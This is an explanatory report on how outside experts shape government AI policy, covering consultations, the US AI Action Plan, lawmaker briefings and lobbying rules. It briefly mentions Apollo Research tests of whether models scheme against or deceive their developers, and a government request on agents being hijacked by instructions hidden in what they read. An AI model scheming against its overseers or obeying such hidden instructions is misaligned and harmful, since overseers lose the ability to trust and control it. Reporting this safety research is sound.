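# How outside experts inform government policy on AI

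## How governments decide on AI, and who advises them from outside

Governments use laws, regulations, spending decisions and technical standards to promote artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its harms. These policies depend on knowledge that governments often lack. Most of the people who build and study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, work for AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and the models' abilities can change noticeably within months. Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union therefore seek outside help. They invite written comments, take briefings, appoint expert panels, hire specialists for limited periods and work with independent teams to test models.

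Many of these outsiders belong to the AI safety and governance communities, the researchers and organisations that study the risks of advanced AI and how to govern it. They disagree about which risks should take priority. Some study catastrophes that future systems might cause, while others study the harm that current systems do to workers, benefit claimants or people the police wrongly identify.

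Outside experts advise officials and decision-makers. Officials are permanent or appointed government employees who prepare, advise on or carry out decisions. Decision-makers are the ministers, legislators, agency heads and others with authority to choose. Both are short of time. James Newport, a former UK Treasury official who directs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, describes an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. According to *AI policy in the US government*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, politicians cannot become expert in every subject they deal with, so they rely on people they trust, and even fairly junior staff can make a large difference to what a government does.

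### Which body does what

A legislature passes laws, approves budgets and questions the executive. In the US Congress, committees do much of the detailed work, and their staff play a larger part in writing bills than the staff of individual members do. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation deals with AI research, industry standards and competition with China, and 80,000 Hours rates it as particularly active on AI legislation. In the United Kingdom, the government normally has a majority in Parliament and ministers introduce most of the bills that become law, so anyone who wants a new law usually has to persuade a department first. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend and adopt them. The EU passed the AI Act this way in 2024.

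Departments prepare policy and spend most of the money. In 2023 the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a white paper, a formal statement of the government's plans, in which it asked existing regulators to apply common principles to AI and declined to create a new AI regulator. In Washington the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, has shaped how federal agencies buy and use AI.

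A regulator applies rules to particular companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, for instance, administers the export controls on advanced chips, which companies use to train AI models. The bureau is part of the Department of Commerce, so the distinction between department and regulator is not always clear.

The Department of Commerce also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and mostly voluntary technical standards. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025) tests AI models. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), is a government research body that tests frontier models. Such bodies report their findings, and ministers, regulators or the AI companies decide how to respond.

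This division of labour matters to outsiders because a sound proposal achieves little at a body that can't carry it out. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President but controls little funding, so it is the wrong place to ask for a research budget. Outsiders may also have to change their argument to suit each agency. Someone seeking public money for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside an AI model, might stress unfair bias to the National Science Foundation and reliability to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Outsiders can also approach American states. 80,000 Hours judges that states move much faster than the federal government, though a federal law could override what they pass.

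### Newport's eight stages of a decision

Newport divides a typical decision in central government into eight stages. He bases the model on his own career, much of it in the British civil service, and offers no study to support it. He calls the second stage "Oxygen", meaning amplification.

| Stage | Who acts | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Anyone who notices an issue | No set document |
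| Amplification | Civil society, researchers, industry | Long reports, press releases, round tables |
| Monitoring | Officials | Internal discussion of whether to escalate |
| Escalation | Officials | A written message to senior leaders |
| Steer | Decision-maker | A reply: ignore, monitor or bring options |
| Advice | Officials | Written options and a recommendation |
| Decision | Decision-maker | A choice |
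| Implementation | Officials | Draft law, a business case or a consultation |

Suppose researchers find that a chatbot gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Their report and the press coverage belong to the amplification stage. Government may do nothing until an official thinks the matter is worth raising with senior people, and their reply may be to keep watching. Officials write the paper used to make the decision only if the decision-maker asks for options.

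That paper is short. The Swift Centre drew up a template for a policy-writing competition that follows the usual British pattern and is three or four pages long. It has room for the background that a Secretary of State (a senior UK minister) needs, up to three options (which can include doing nothing) with their risks, costs and means of implementation, and a reasoned recommendation. A long technical report therefore reaches the minister, if at all, as a few sentences in an official's words. Newport thinks that ideas get distorted at each hand-off, because people misunderstand them or give them a different priority, and he complains that most AI safety work never gets past the first two stages.

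The model assumes that somebody is in a position to decide. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to people who evaluate public programmes, Carol Weiss doubted that this holds for most large programmes. Her profession had long told its members to find the key decision-maker, keep the report short and make explicit recommendations. In her experience this advice worked occasionally, mostly in small programmes where people's interests were similar. Elsewhere, several parties bargained over the outcome, and a study that claimed to give the one right answer was either used by one party against the others or ignored. Many decisions had no single moment of choice. Different offices took small steps, someone hired new staff or followed a precedent, and people could see only in retrospect that a decision had formed.

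Newport's chain and Weiss's objection probably apply to different situations. A British minister who must approve or reject a testing programme resembles the reader Newport writes for. A bill in Congress, which has to get through committees, two chambers and the President, looks much more like the bargaining Weiss describes.

### The organisations that advise from outside

Outside organisations are easiest to tell apart by what they produce, although several produce more than one thing.

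Research institutes write reports, forecasts and policy options. RAND, the best known, does research under contract to US federal agencies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, specialise in AI. Institutes often use their reports to start conversations with policymakers. Staff at one American think tank use theirs mostly as an excuse to ask for meetings, since policymakers rarely have time to read 50 pages, or even 15. Think tanks also employ political staff whose party is out of office, so someone who writes reports there may be receiving them as a government official a few years later.

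University centres produce studies and data, and they train people who later go into government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University analyses chips, research talent and investment for a national security audience. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes a yearly collection of AI statistics.

Technical evaluators produce results from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. METR, a Californian non-profit, estimates the longest tasks a model can finish reliably, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who use or develop them.

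Advocacy groups campaign for particular decisions, brief legislators and sometimes draft bills. ControlAI, a British group where Newport was once head of policy, and Encode, a US group, both press for binding rules on the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

Some groups focus on rights and document the harm AI does to people now. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of large technology companies, and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London examines, among other things, how public services use AI. Organisations that put catastrophic risk first compete with these groups for the attention of the same few officials.

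Weiss observed that American legislators were warier of academics who claimed to be impartial than of interest groups. They knew what an interest group wanted, assumed that it exaggerated and left its opponents to point out the errors, but they wondered why an academic was offering help. Her observation is almost forty years old and concerns social programmes, so it can only suggest how legislators treat AI researchers today. Still, it gives organisations some reason to be open about what they want.

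### Three ways of using research

Success for an adviser could mean several things, which political scientists have had terms for since the 1970s. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces these terms. In 1977 Robert Rich distinguished instrumental use, where an official can document the specific way a study served a decision, from conceptual use, where knowledge changes how a policymaker thinks about an issue but leads to no traceable action. In the same year Karin Knorr described symbolic use, where a government may announce a study to appear active while it postpones action or, more commonly, cite data to support a decision it made for other reasons.

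Weiss, whom later writers often credit with the whole scheme, also described how conceptual use comes about, a process she called "enlightenment". She argued that single findings seldom settle anything, but that ideas from research gradually enter the way informed people talk about a subject and so shape which problems they see and which remedies they consider. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career between education research and policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than the instrumental use researchers tend to hope for.

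Speakers in Washington policy debates used to claim that China was far outspending the United States on AI. Researchers at a think tank doubted this and worked out a better estimate, and people in the field say the claim then dropped out of use. This use of research was conceptual, because the estimate changed a shared belief but no budget change can be traced to it. It would have been instrumental if a committee had used the estimate to set a research budget, and symbolic if a senator had quoted it to defend a vote already cast. These categories can be hard to separate in practice. Alkin and King cite Donald Pelz, who noted in 1978 that evidence which merely strengthens an official's belief in an option already adopted counts as conceptual, but the same evidence becomes symbolic once the official uses it to persuade a legislative committee.

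Instrumental use is rare because it requires many conditions, which Weiss set out in a 1979 paper that AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. There must be a well-defined decision and people with the authority to take it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and somebody must have worked out which information. The findings must then be clear, strong and easy to understand, arrive while the decision is open, and not offend powerful political interests. Weiss thought that studies which met these conditions mostly affected narrow, low-level decisions. She also thought enlightenment was unsafe to rely on, because wrong generalisations spread through it as easily as right ones and sensational studies crowd out important ones. The inflated picture of Chinese spending, for example, had become common knowledge.

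### Policy windows

Timing, one item on Weiss's list, is the whole subject of a theory by the political scientist John Kingdon (2013), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book that first appeared in 1984. Kingdon studied the US federal government and rejected the orderly sequence in which leaders identify a problem, officials work out solutions and leaders pick the best. He described three streams that run largely independently of one another. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain them as follows:

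- In the problem stream, attention jumps to an issue, often after a dramatic event, and soon jumps away again.
- In the policy stream, researchers, legislative staff, budget analysts and interest groups develop solutions slowly, and revise them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the public and to elected leaders.
- In the politics stream, an election, a shift in the national mood or pressure from organised groups gives decision-makers a motive to act.

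A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Developing a solution usually takes longer than public attention lasts, so the solution has to exist beforehand. Kingdon described advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers already know that a solution exists. Kingdon's account differs from Newport's chain, in which officials write the options after a leader asks for them.

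An open window does not guarantee a working policy. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, joining the streams puts an issue on the agenda. Governments must still settle the legal text, budget and staff. The theory is also hard to test, and a window is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Scholars published more than 300 substantial applications of the theory between 2000 and 2014, in at least 65 countries, and Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether researchers can identify causes precisely with a metaphor flexible enough to fit so many cases.

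The founding of AISI fits Kingdon's account well. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the spring of 2023 prominent scientists warned publicly of extreme risks. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and in October 2023, a week before hosting an international summit on it, he announced an institute that would test frontier models. This sequence does not prove that the 2021 proposal led to the institute, because other people had similar ideas and a government looking for something to announce might have come up with the same idea on its own.

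## Written responses to public consultations

A public consultation is a government's open call for written views, and anyone may respond. Responding costs little and is unusually visible, because governments often publish the responses. An organisation with no contacts in a ministry can put a proposal on the record alongside those from companies, universities and members of the public. The legal form of the call determines what officials must do with the proposal.

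### From the call to the reply

A consultation opens with a notice that gives the subject, the deadline and usually some questions. The government may attach a draft or a discussion paper. Respondents send their answers by email or web form. Officials then remove duplicates and anything they can't publish, group the rest by question or type of respondent, and summarise the main points for the people drafting the policy. Officials do much of this by hand, though governments have begun to use language models for it. In 2025 the Scottish Government tried Consult, a tool built by a UK government team, on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the themes the tool picked out.

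The duty to reply is strongest in US rulemaking, the process by which federal agencies make binding regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before the final rule takes effect (Aaronson and Moreno, *Lost in Translation*, 2025). The courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments, roughly those that raise a relevant point that would call for changing the rule if the agency accepted it. A comment that only expresses support or dislike doesn't qualify. The agency may reject a significant comment, but it must give reasons, and a court can block the rule if the agency doesn't. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to an objection in the comments.

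Agencies issue requests for information to collect ideas, often before they have proposed anything, and do not have to answer the responses. Much of US federal policy on AI has developed through these requests or with no required consultation at all. For example, export controls on advanced chips are exempt by statute from the comment procedure, although the Bureau of Industry and Security often invites comments anyway.

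When a British government department consults the public, the courts expect it to do so while its proposals can still change and to consider the responses conscientiously. The department normally publishes a response, but it doesn't have to answer each significant point as a US agency does. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells its staff to publish a summary of the responses and explain how they took those responses into account.

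### Whose comments change US rules

Researchers can study influence on rulemaking fairly directly by comparing the proposed rule with the final one and looking for changes that commenters requested. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this for more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of final rules, but other commenters did not. The influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had not found this bias.

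Some of the influence may come at a later stage. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the Office of Management and Budget and found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but the study found no similar association when only public interest groups did.

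Commenters who look independent may have financial ties to companies. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), matched comments on US rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from companies' charitable foundations. A non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after receiving its money, and the non-profit's comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

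These findings are correlations, and companies may do better partly because they know what a rule would cost and can supply figures the agency lacks. Comparing a proposed rule with a final one also misses anything people persuaded the agency to put in or leave out before it published the proposal. None of the three studies concerns AI, and their results may not apply to requests for information, where there is often no draft to compare.

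### The request on the US AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what should go into an AI Action Plan, which President Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) set a deadline of 15 March and a limit of 15 pages. The President had already decided that the plan should sustain American "AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessary burdens. Within those aims, people could write about any AI policy topic, and the notice listed twenty, from chips to intellectual property.

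The government promised only to take comments "into consideration". Respondents also had to include a statement that let the government reuse their text "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy a paragraph from a submission into the plan without saying where it came from.

OSTP published 10,068 responses in April. Officials had already removed duplicates and responses that did not address the request, according to NITRD, the federal research coordination office that collected the submissions. The White House (2025) presented the number of responses as proof of Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

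About 93% of the responses came from individuals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI to extract recommendations from all the responses and described the results in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Around 95% of the individual responses dealt with AI and copyright, and many of these discussed the effects on artists. More than 90% were extremely short, were negative in tone and had no substantive content.

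Organisations submitted about 755 responses. IFP analysed 721 of these and counted 4,784 separate recommendations, including 1,129 on infrastructure, 605 on gathering evidence of AI's risks and 194 on export controls. Think tanks tended to write about security and export controls. Companies that develop frontier models favoured infrastructure and deregulation, and tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks.

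*How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) summarised what individual organisations wanted. Encode asked the government to protect AI whistleblowers and to designate frontier models as critical infrastructure, so that their developers would have to report cyber incidents. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit research group, wanted full funding for the US AI Safety Institute and "red lines" against AI systems that violate privacy or civil rights. Google and OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic wanted the Safety Institute to develop ways to check models for national security risks.

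### Sorting the responses with language models

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), analysed the same responses in two ways. One was a close reading of 45 responses: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

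The researchers used a language model to label each response in the full set with an institution type (Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society) and up to two of six "worldviews". An "accelerationist", for example, wants rapid development and little regulation, while a "safety advocate" gives priority to preventing catastrophic risks. The researchers first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on about 99% of institution types and 85% of worldviews, so the researchers chose Gemini, which cost much less. The analysis excluded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" The final set had 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

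Two models can agree and both be wrong, so the percentages measure consistency, not accuracy. The high figure for institution types is unsurprising because the instructions to the model named the 16 Big Tech companies. After the comparison, the researchers revised the instructions to separate overlapping worldviews, so the 85% doesn't describe the final version. The "Civil Society" label is very broad, covering private individuals, trade associations and JPMorgan Chase as well as civil rights groups.

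The close reading is more informative about organisations. Companies broadly agreed that America should lead in AI and that the federal government should invest in infrastructure, but disagreed about openness. Meta opposed export controls on open models, which anyone can download, while Anthropic wanted controls on some models. Hardly any company argued mainly for safety, and Carvão and colleagues treat Anthropic as the notable exception. Civil rights and digital rights groups asked for bias audits, open procurement and a means of redress for people harmed by AI systems. The working paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it could not assess which requests the plan adopted.

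### What the plan contained

The White House released the 28-page plan on 23 July. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) compared it with the comments from organisations. The table shows the main results.

| Subject | What organisations said | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Education and retraining | Very frequent calls for investment | Included, drawing on executive orders Trump had already signed |
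| Data centres and energy | Frequent calls for investment | Included, plus faster permits and weaker environmental rules |
| Public-private collaboration | Wide support | Included, with large roles for NIST and the National Science Foundation |
| NIST's voluntary AI risk framework | Many wanted to keep or extend it | Kept, minus references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few | A top priority |
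| Copyright | A concern for many | Absent |
| A national privacy law | Frequent calls for one | Absent |
| Guardrails on high-risk uses | Many in favour | Absent, apart from research and testing |

The number of comments clearly did not decide the outcome. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised copyright, but the plan has nothing on it, though Trump spoke about it when he announced the plan. The parts of the plan that match the comments are weak evidence that the comments had an effect, because the government had announced its support for innovation and American leadership before anyone wrote in, and companies had good reason to present their requests in those terms. A privacy law would have needed Congress, and the plan left legislation out. European-style guardrails conflicted with the purpose stated in the notice.

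The plan has no force of law, as IAPP points out, so a recommendation included in it still needed further action to become binding. However, Trump signed three binding executive orders alongside the plan.

### Following one recommendation

One item in the plan closely resembles a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (14 March 2025), IAPS asked the government to have NIST and industry identify hardware features that could help enforce export controls and deter chip smuggling. As a first step, it suggested studying the feasibility of "delay-based location verification for AI chips", in which a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. A chip declared to be in Singapore but smuggled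 to Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore quickly enough.

Four months later, the plan recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Both texts use the phrase "location verification" and include a role for industry.

The idea could also have reached the drafters in other ways. Members of Congress had introduced bills on chip location in May, between the submission and the plan. In TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025), Representative Bill Foster, who helped introduce one of them, says that the recommendation "aligns closely" with the Chip Security Act. IAPS had also published a paper on the technique in April 2024, which officials might have read instead of the submission. Other respondents recommended location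 features for chips too, and these were a recurring theme when IFP grouped the recommendations on export controls.

The drafters also brought their own knowledge. Dean Ball told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that when OSTP recruited him he was told the job would heavily involve leading the drafting. He had previously held posts at the Mercatus Center and the Hoover Institution, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Given that background, he had probably come across many of the proposals before the consultation opened.

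Better evidence would be an earlier draft without the item, a drafter's account of where it came from, or an unusual detail that appears only in the submission and the plan. The plan's recommendation leaves out the details most specific to IAPS, which are the delay-based method and the study by NIST. It is also easy to pick out the matches afterwards and forget the recommendations that did not match. On the same page, for example, IAPS asked for export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. The government restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then said in July, about a week before it released the plan, that it would allow them again.

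As with the 2021 proposal that preceded AISI, no single organisation can claim the credit for the plan's section on interpretability. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policies, includes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA. IFP had asked for a "grand challenge" on interpretability that defence agencies could coordinate, with prizes and advance commitments to buy successful solutions. The plan involves a defence agency but includes neither funding method. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which also works on interpretability policy, said that proposals in the plan "echo" earlier ones. Together, the organisations may have made the idea look like the obvious choice.

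When a government programme covers only some of an adviser's priorities, the adviser can still ask officials to add others. IAPS welcomed the DARPA programme and asked officials to add research on how multiple AI agents interact, a topic it had listed among its priorities in March.

Officials could adopt recommendations from submissions like this one with little rewriting. IAPS assigned most of its recommendations to a named agency ("Direct NIST to", "Direct BIS to"), and the plan consists largely of actions in the same form.

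### Australia, the United States and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared three consultations, asking who took part and whether the government gave any evidence that it had used the answers. The US case is an earlier request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, about AI models with openly available weights. Weights are the numerical values a model acquires in training.

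| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models with open weights | A national AI roadmap |
| Open for comment | June to August 2023 | February to March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 received, 447 published | 326 | 73 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 36%, companies 24% | Individuals 74%, companies 9% | Academia 58%, private sector 25% |
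| Evidence of use | A report linking concerns to planned measures | General statements that it had listened | A general claim that comments improved the roadmap |

Australia made the most effort. As well as the written consultation, it held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller round tables. In January 2024 it published an interim response that summarised the concerns, cited particular submissions and announced a temporary expert group to advise on AI guardrails, partly to answer calls for specialised oversight.

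The NTIA put nine main questions and 52 sub-questions to the public, and most respondents answered only a few. Its head said in a speech that the agency had listened to people's concerns, but did not say what those concerns were. Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in the agency's final report to show how the comments had influenced it.

Colombia's science ministry published its final AI roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes that came from the public. The ministry told researchers that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant contributions, though six days left little time to do so.

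Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia, where by their own account public comments influenced the creation of the expert group. Their method also depends on what governments choose to disclose, so it would miss an official who quietly changed a paragraph after reading a good submission. Their claims about who takes part are better supported. Well under 1% of the population answered in each country, and they argue that calls for comment mostly reach people who already follow policy closely. This is a serious fault if the government wants to know what the public thinks, but it matters less if the government needs technical information that only a few hundred people have.

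A consultation of the second kind opened in January 2026, when CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, asked for information on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as running code or sending email with little supervision. Responses were due by 9 March. The questions included how attackers could take control of an agent through instructions hidden in the material it reads, and how to measure and limit that risk. This too was a request for information, so CAISI did not have to reply to anyone. But a safety organisation with test results could offer specific evidence to officials who work on the same problem. Its submission probably had a better chance of a careful reading than it would have had among the 10,068 responses on the Action Plan.

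## Briefing legislators and helping to write bills

In a briefing, an adviser meets a legislator or the legislator's staff, explains an issue and takes questions. The adviser knows who is listening and can correct a misunderstanding, unlike an organisation that answers a consultation. Some advisers go further and help to write a bill, find supporters for it and bargain over its wording.

### From the request to the follow-up

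The British campaign group ControlAI has described its briefings in unusual detail. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, covers the meetings she held with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She held another eight meetings with staff alone. She works for ControlAI and hopes others will learn from its methods, so her account is more reliable on how the meetings went than on what they achieved.

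ControlAI began without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't answer, because parliamentarians receive far more messages than they can deal with and a reply may depend on whose message is at the top of the inbox that day. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

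Two people from ControlAI usually attended each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. She estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. Few had anyone who could study the subject for them. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none.

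García Martínez began by showing parliamentarians a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, and let them read the list of signatories. She shares the view that AI could cause human extinction, but thought a campaigner's word would carry little authority. She then explained that developers train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they do not fully understand how it works. For evidence, she recommends experiments such as Apollo Research's tests of whether models scheme against their developers.

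She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. She acknowledges that a listener can reject this argument by denying that AI is similar enough to those products. Engineers also agree on how to calculate the load a bridge can bear, but nobody has an equivalent method for a frontier model.

Staff asked more questions than parliamentarians did and were more open about what they hadn't understood, so García Martínez tried out new arguments on them first. Some of the people she met suspected that company bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investment. A staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any unacceptably risky project. Another interrupted her halfway through to ask what a parliamentarian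 could do about the problem. After that, she mentioned possible next steps earlier in her meetings.

She brought recent press articles to meetings, and parliamentarians often asked to keep them. She also cited a poll ControlAI had run with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. Each briefing included a request to support the campaign publicly. Later meetings covered specific initiatives.

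American offices seem to need similar basic help. A second article by García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes a Washington advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024 this advocate met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Some of these offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee, which deals with such laws. A few months later, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. The gap in whistleblower law is the more useful one for an adviser to find, because a legislator can close it with a bill.

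### Counting supporters

ControlAI judges its briefings largely by how many parliamentarians then sign a short public statement. Signatories cite the experts' warning about extinction, say that superintelligent systems (broadly, AI that exceeds human abilities) would compromise national and global security, and ask the UK for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Several staff members and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

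By May 2025 about one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) reports 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, and puts the success rate at 48.5% of parliamentarians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign. Its writers declare a conflict of interest because their group collaborates with ControlAI. Outside Britain the work is newer. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

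These are high numbers for about three full-time staff in Britain. However, there is no comparison group, and parliamentarians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. García Martínez also points to other causes, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. She says recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 signatures, when supporters began to introduce their colleagues, so later signatures do not measure the effect of a briefing alone.

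A signature from a backbencher, a member who holds no government post, also changes little unless ministers respond. Ministers mostly hear from companies. lgonza counted 314 ministerial meetings about AI at the UK's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, in which industry participants outnumbered others by almost nine to one. ControlAI had none of these meetings, although it did brief the Prime Minister's office.

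### Supplying the text

In March 2026 some of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament, a cross-party group of MPs, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. One advantage of amending a government bill, rather than writing a new one, is that the government has already found parliamentary time for it.

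Outsiders can also write a complete bill. ControlAI prepared one with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the Prime Minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*. In September 2026 Sobel introduced another bill written by ControlAI, which would prohibit the development and use of superintelligent AI. He used a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass because they lack government support and parliamentary time, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

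More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill's next debate is due on 13 November.

In the United States, advisers have also written whole bills, as the Center for AI Policy did with its model legislation. Others endorse bills that legislators propose. For example, several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the federal ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled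 Congress.

In California, a bill's formal "sponsor" is normally an outside organisation that proposes the bill or leads the campaign for it. The member who introduces the bill, known in Congress as the sponsor, is called the "author". A sponsor may bring the author an idea or a draft, which the legislature's lawyers turn into legal text. The sponsor then recruits other supporters, provides witnesses for committee hearings, answers technical questions from staff and helps the author decide which amendments to accept.

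Opponents also write to the committee and send witnesses, and they offer to withdraw their opposition in return for specific changes. Legislative staff then summarise both sides in a published analysis. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide early which parts of a proposal are essential and to be ready to concede the rest. The sponsors of two AI bills in California had to make that choice repeatedly.

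### What US tax law allows a charity to do

Many American research organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts them from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. These charities may not support or oppose candidates for office, but they may lobby if lobbying is not a "substantial part" of what they do. Because the code leaves "substantial" vague, many charities choose an alternative test, the 501(h) election, which sets the limit in dollars.

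Under this test, a charity's annual limit on lobbying spending is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. For a charity that spends $2 million, the limit is $250,000. At most a quarter of the limit may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

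Telling legislators or their staff what one thinks of specific legislation counts as direct lobbying. A proposal that nobody has introduced can also be specific legislation, so a charity that drafts a bill and asks a senator to introduce it is lobbying. Several activities that matter to AI researchers do not count:

- explaining a technology or a risk without taking a position on specific legislation
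- publishing non-partisan research, which may reach a conclusion about a bill if it gives the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves and does not urge them to contact legislators
- giving technical advice or testimony after a committee asks for it in writing (a request from one legislator is not enough)
- commenting on a regulation that an agency has proposed.

A researcher at a charity can show a senator's staff that a model helped a novice with a dangerous task, and this counts as education. If the researcher also urges the senator to vote for a particular bill, the charity has to count the cost of the meeting as lobbying. Organisations that want to do more lobbying often set up a sister body under section 501(c)(4). This body has no fixed limit on lobbying, but its donors get no tax deduction. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has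 one called the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

### SB 1047 and the veto

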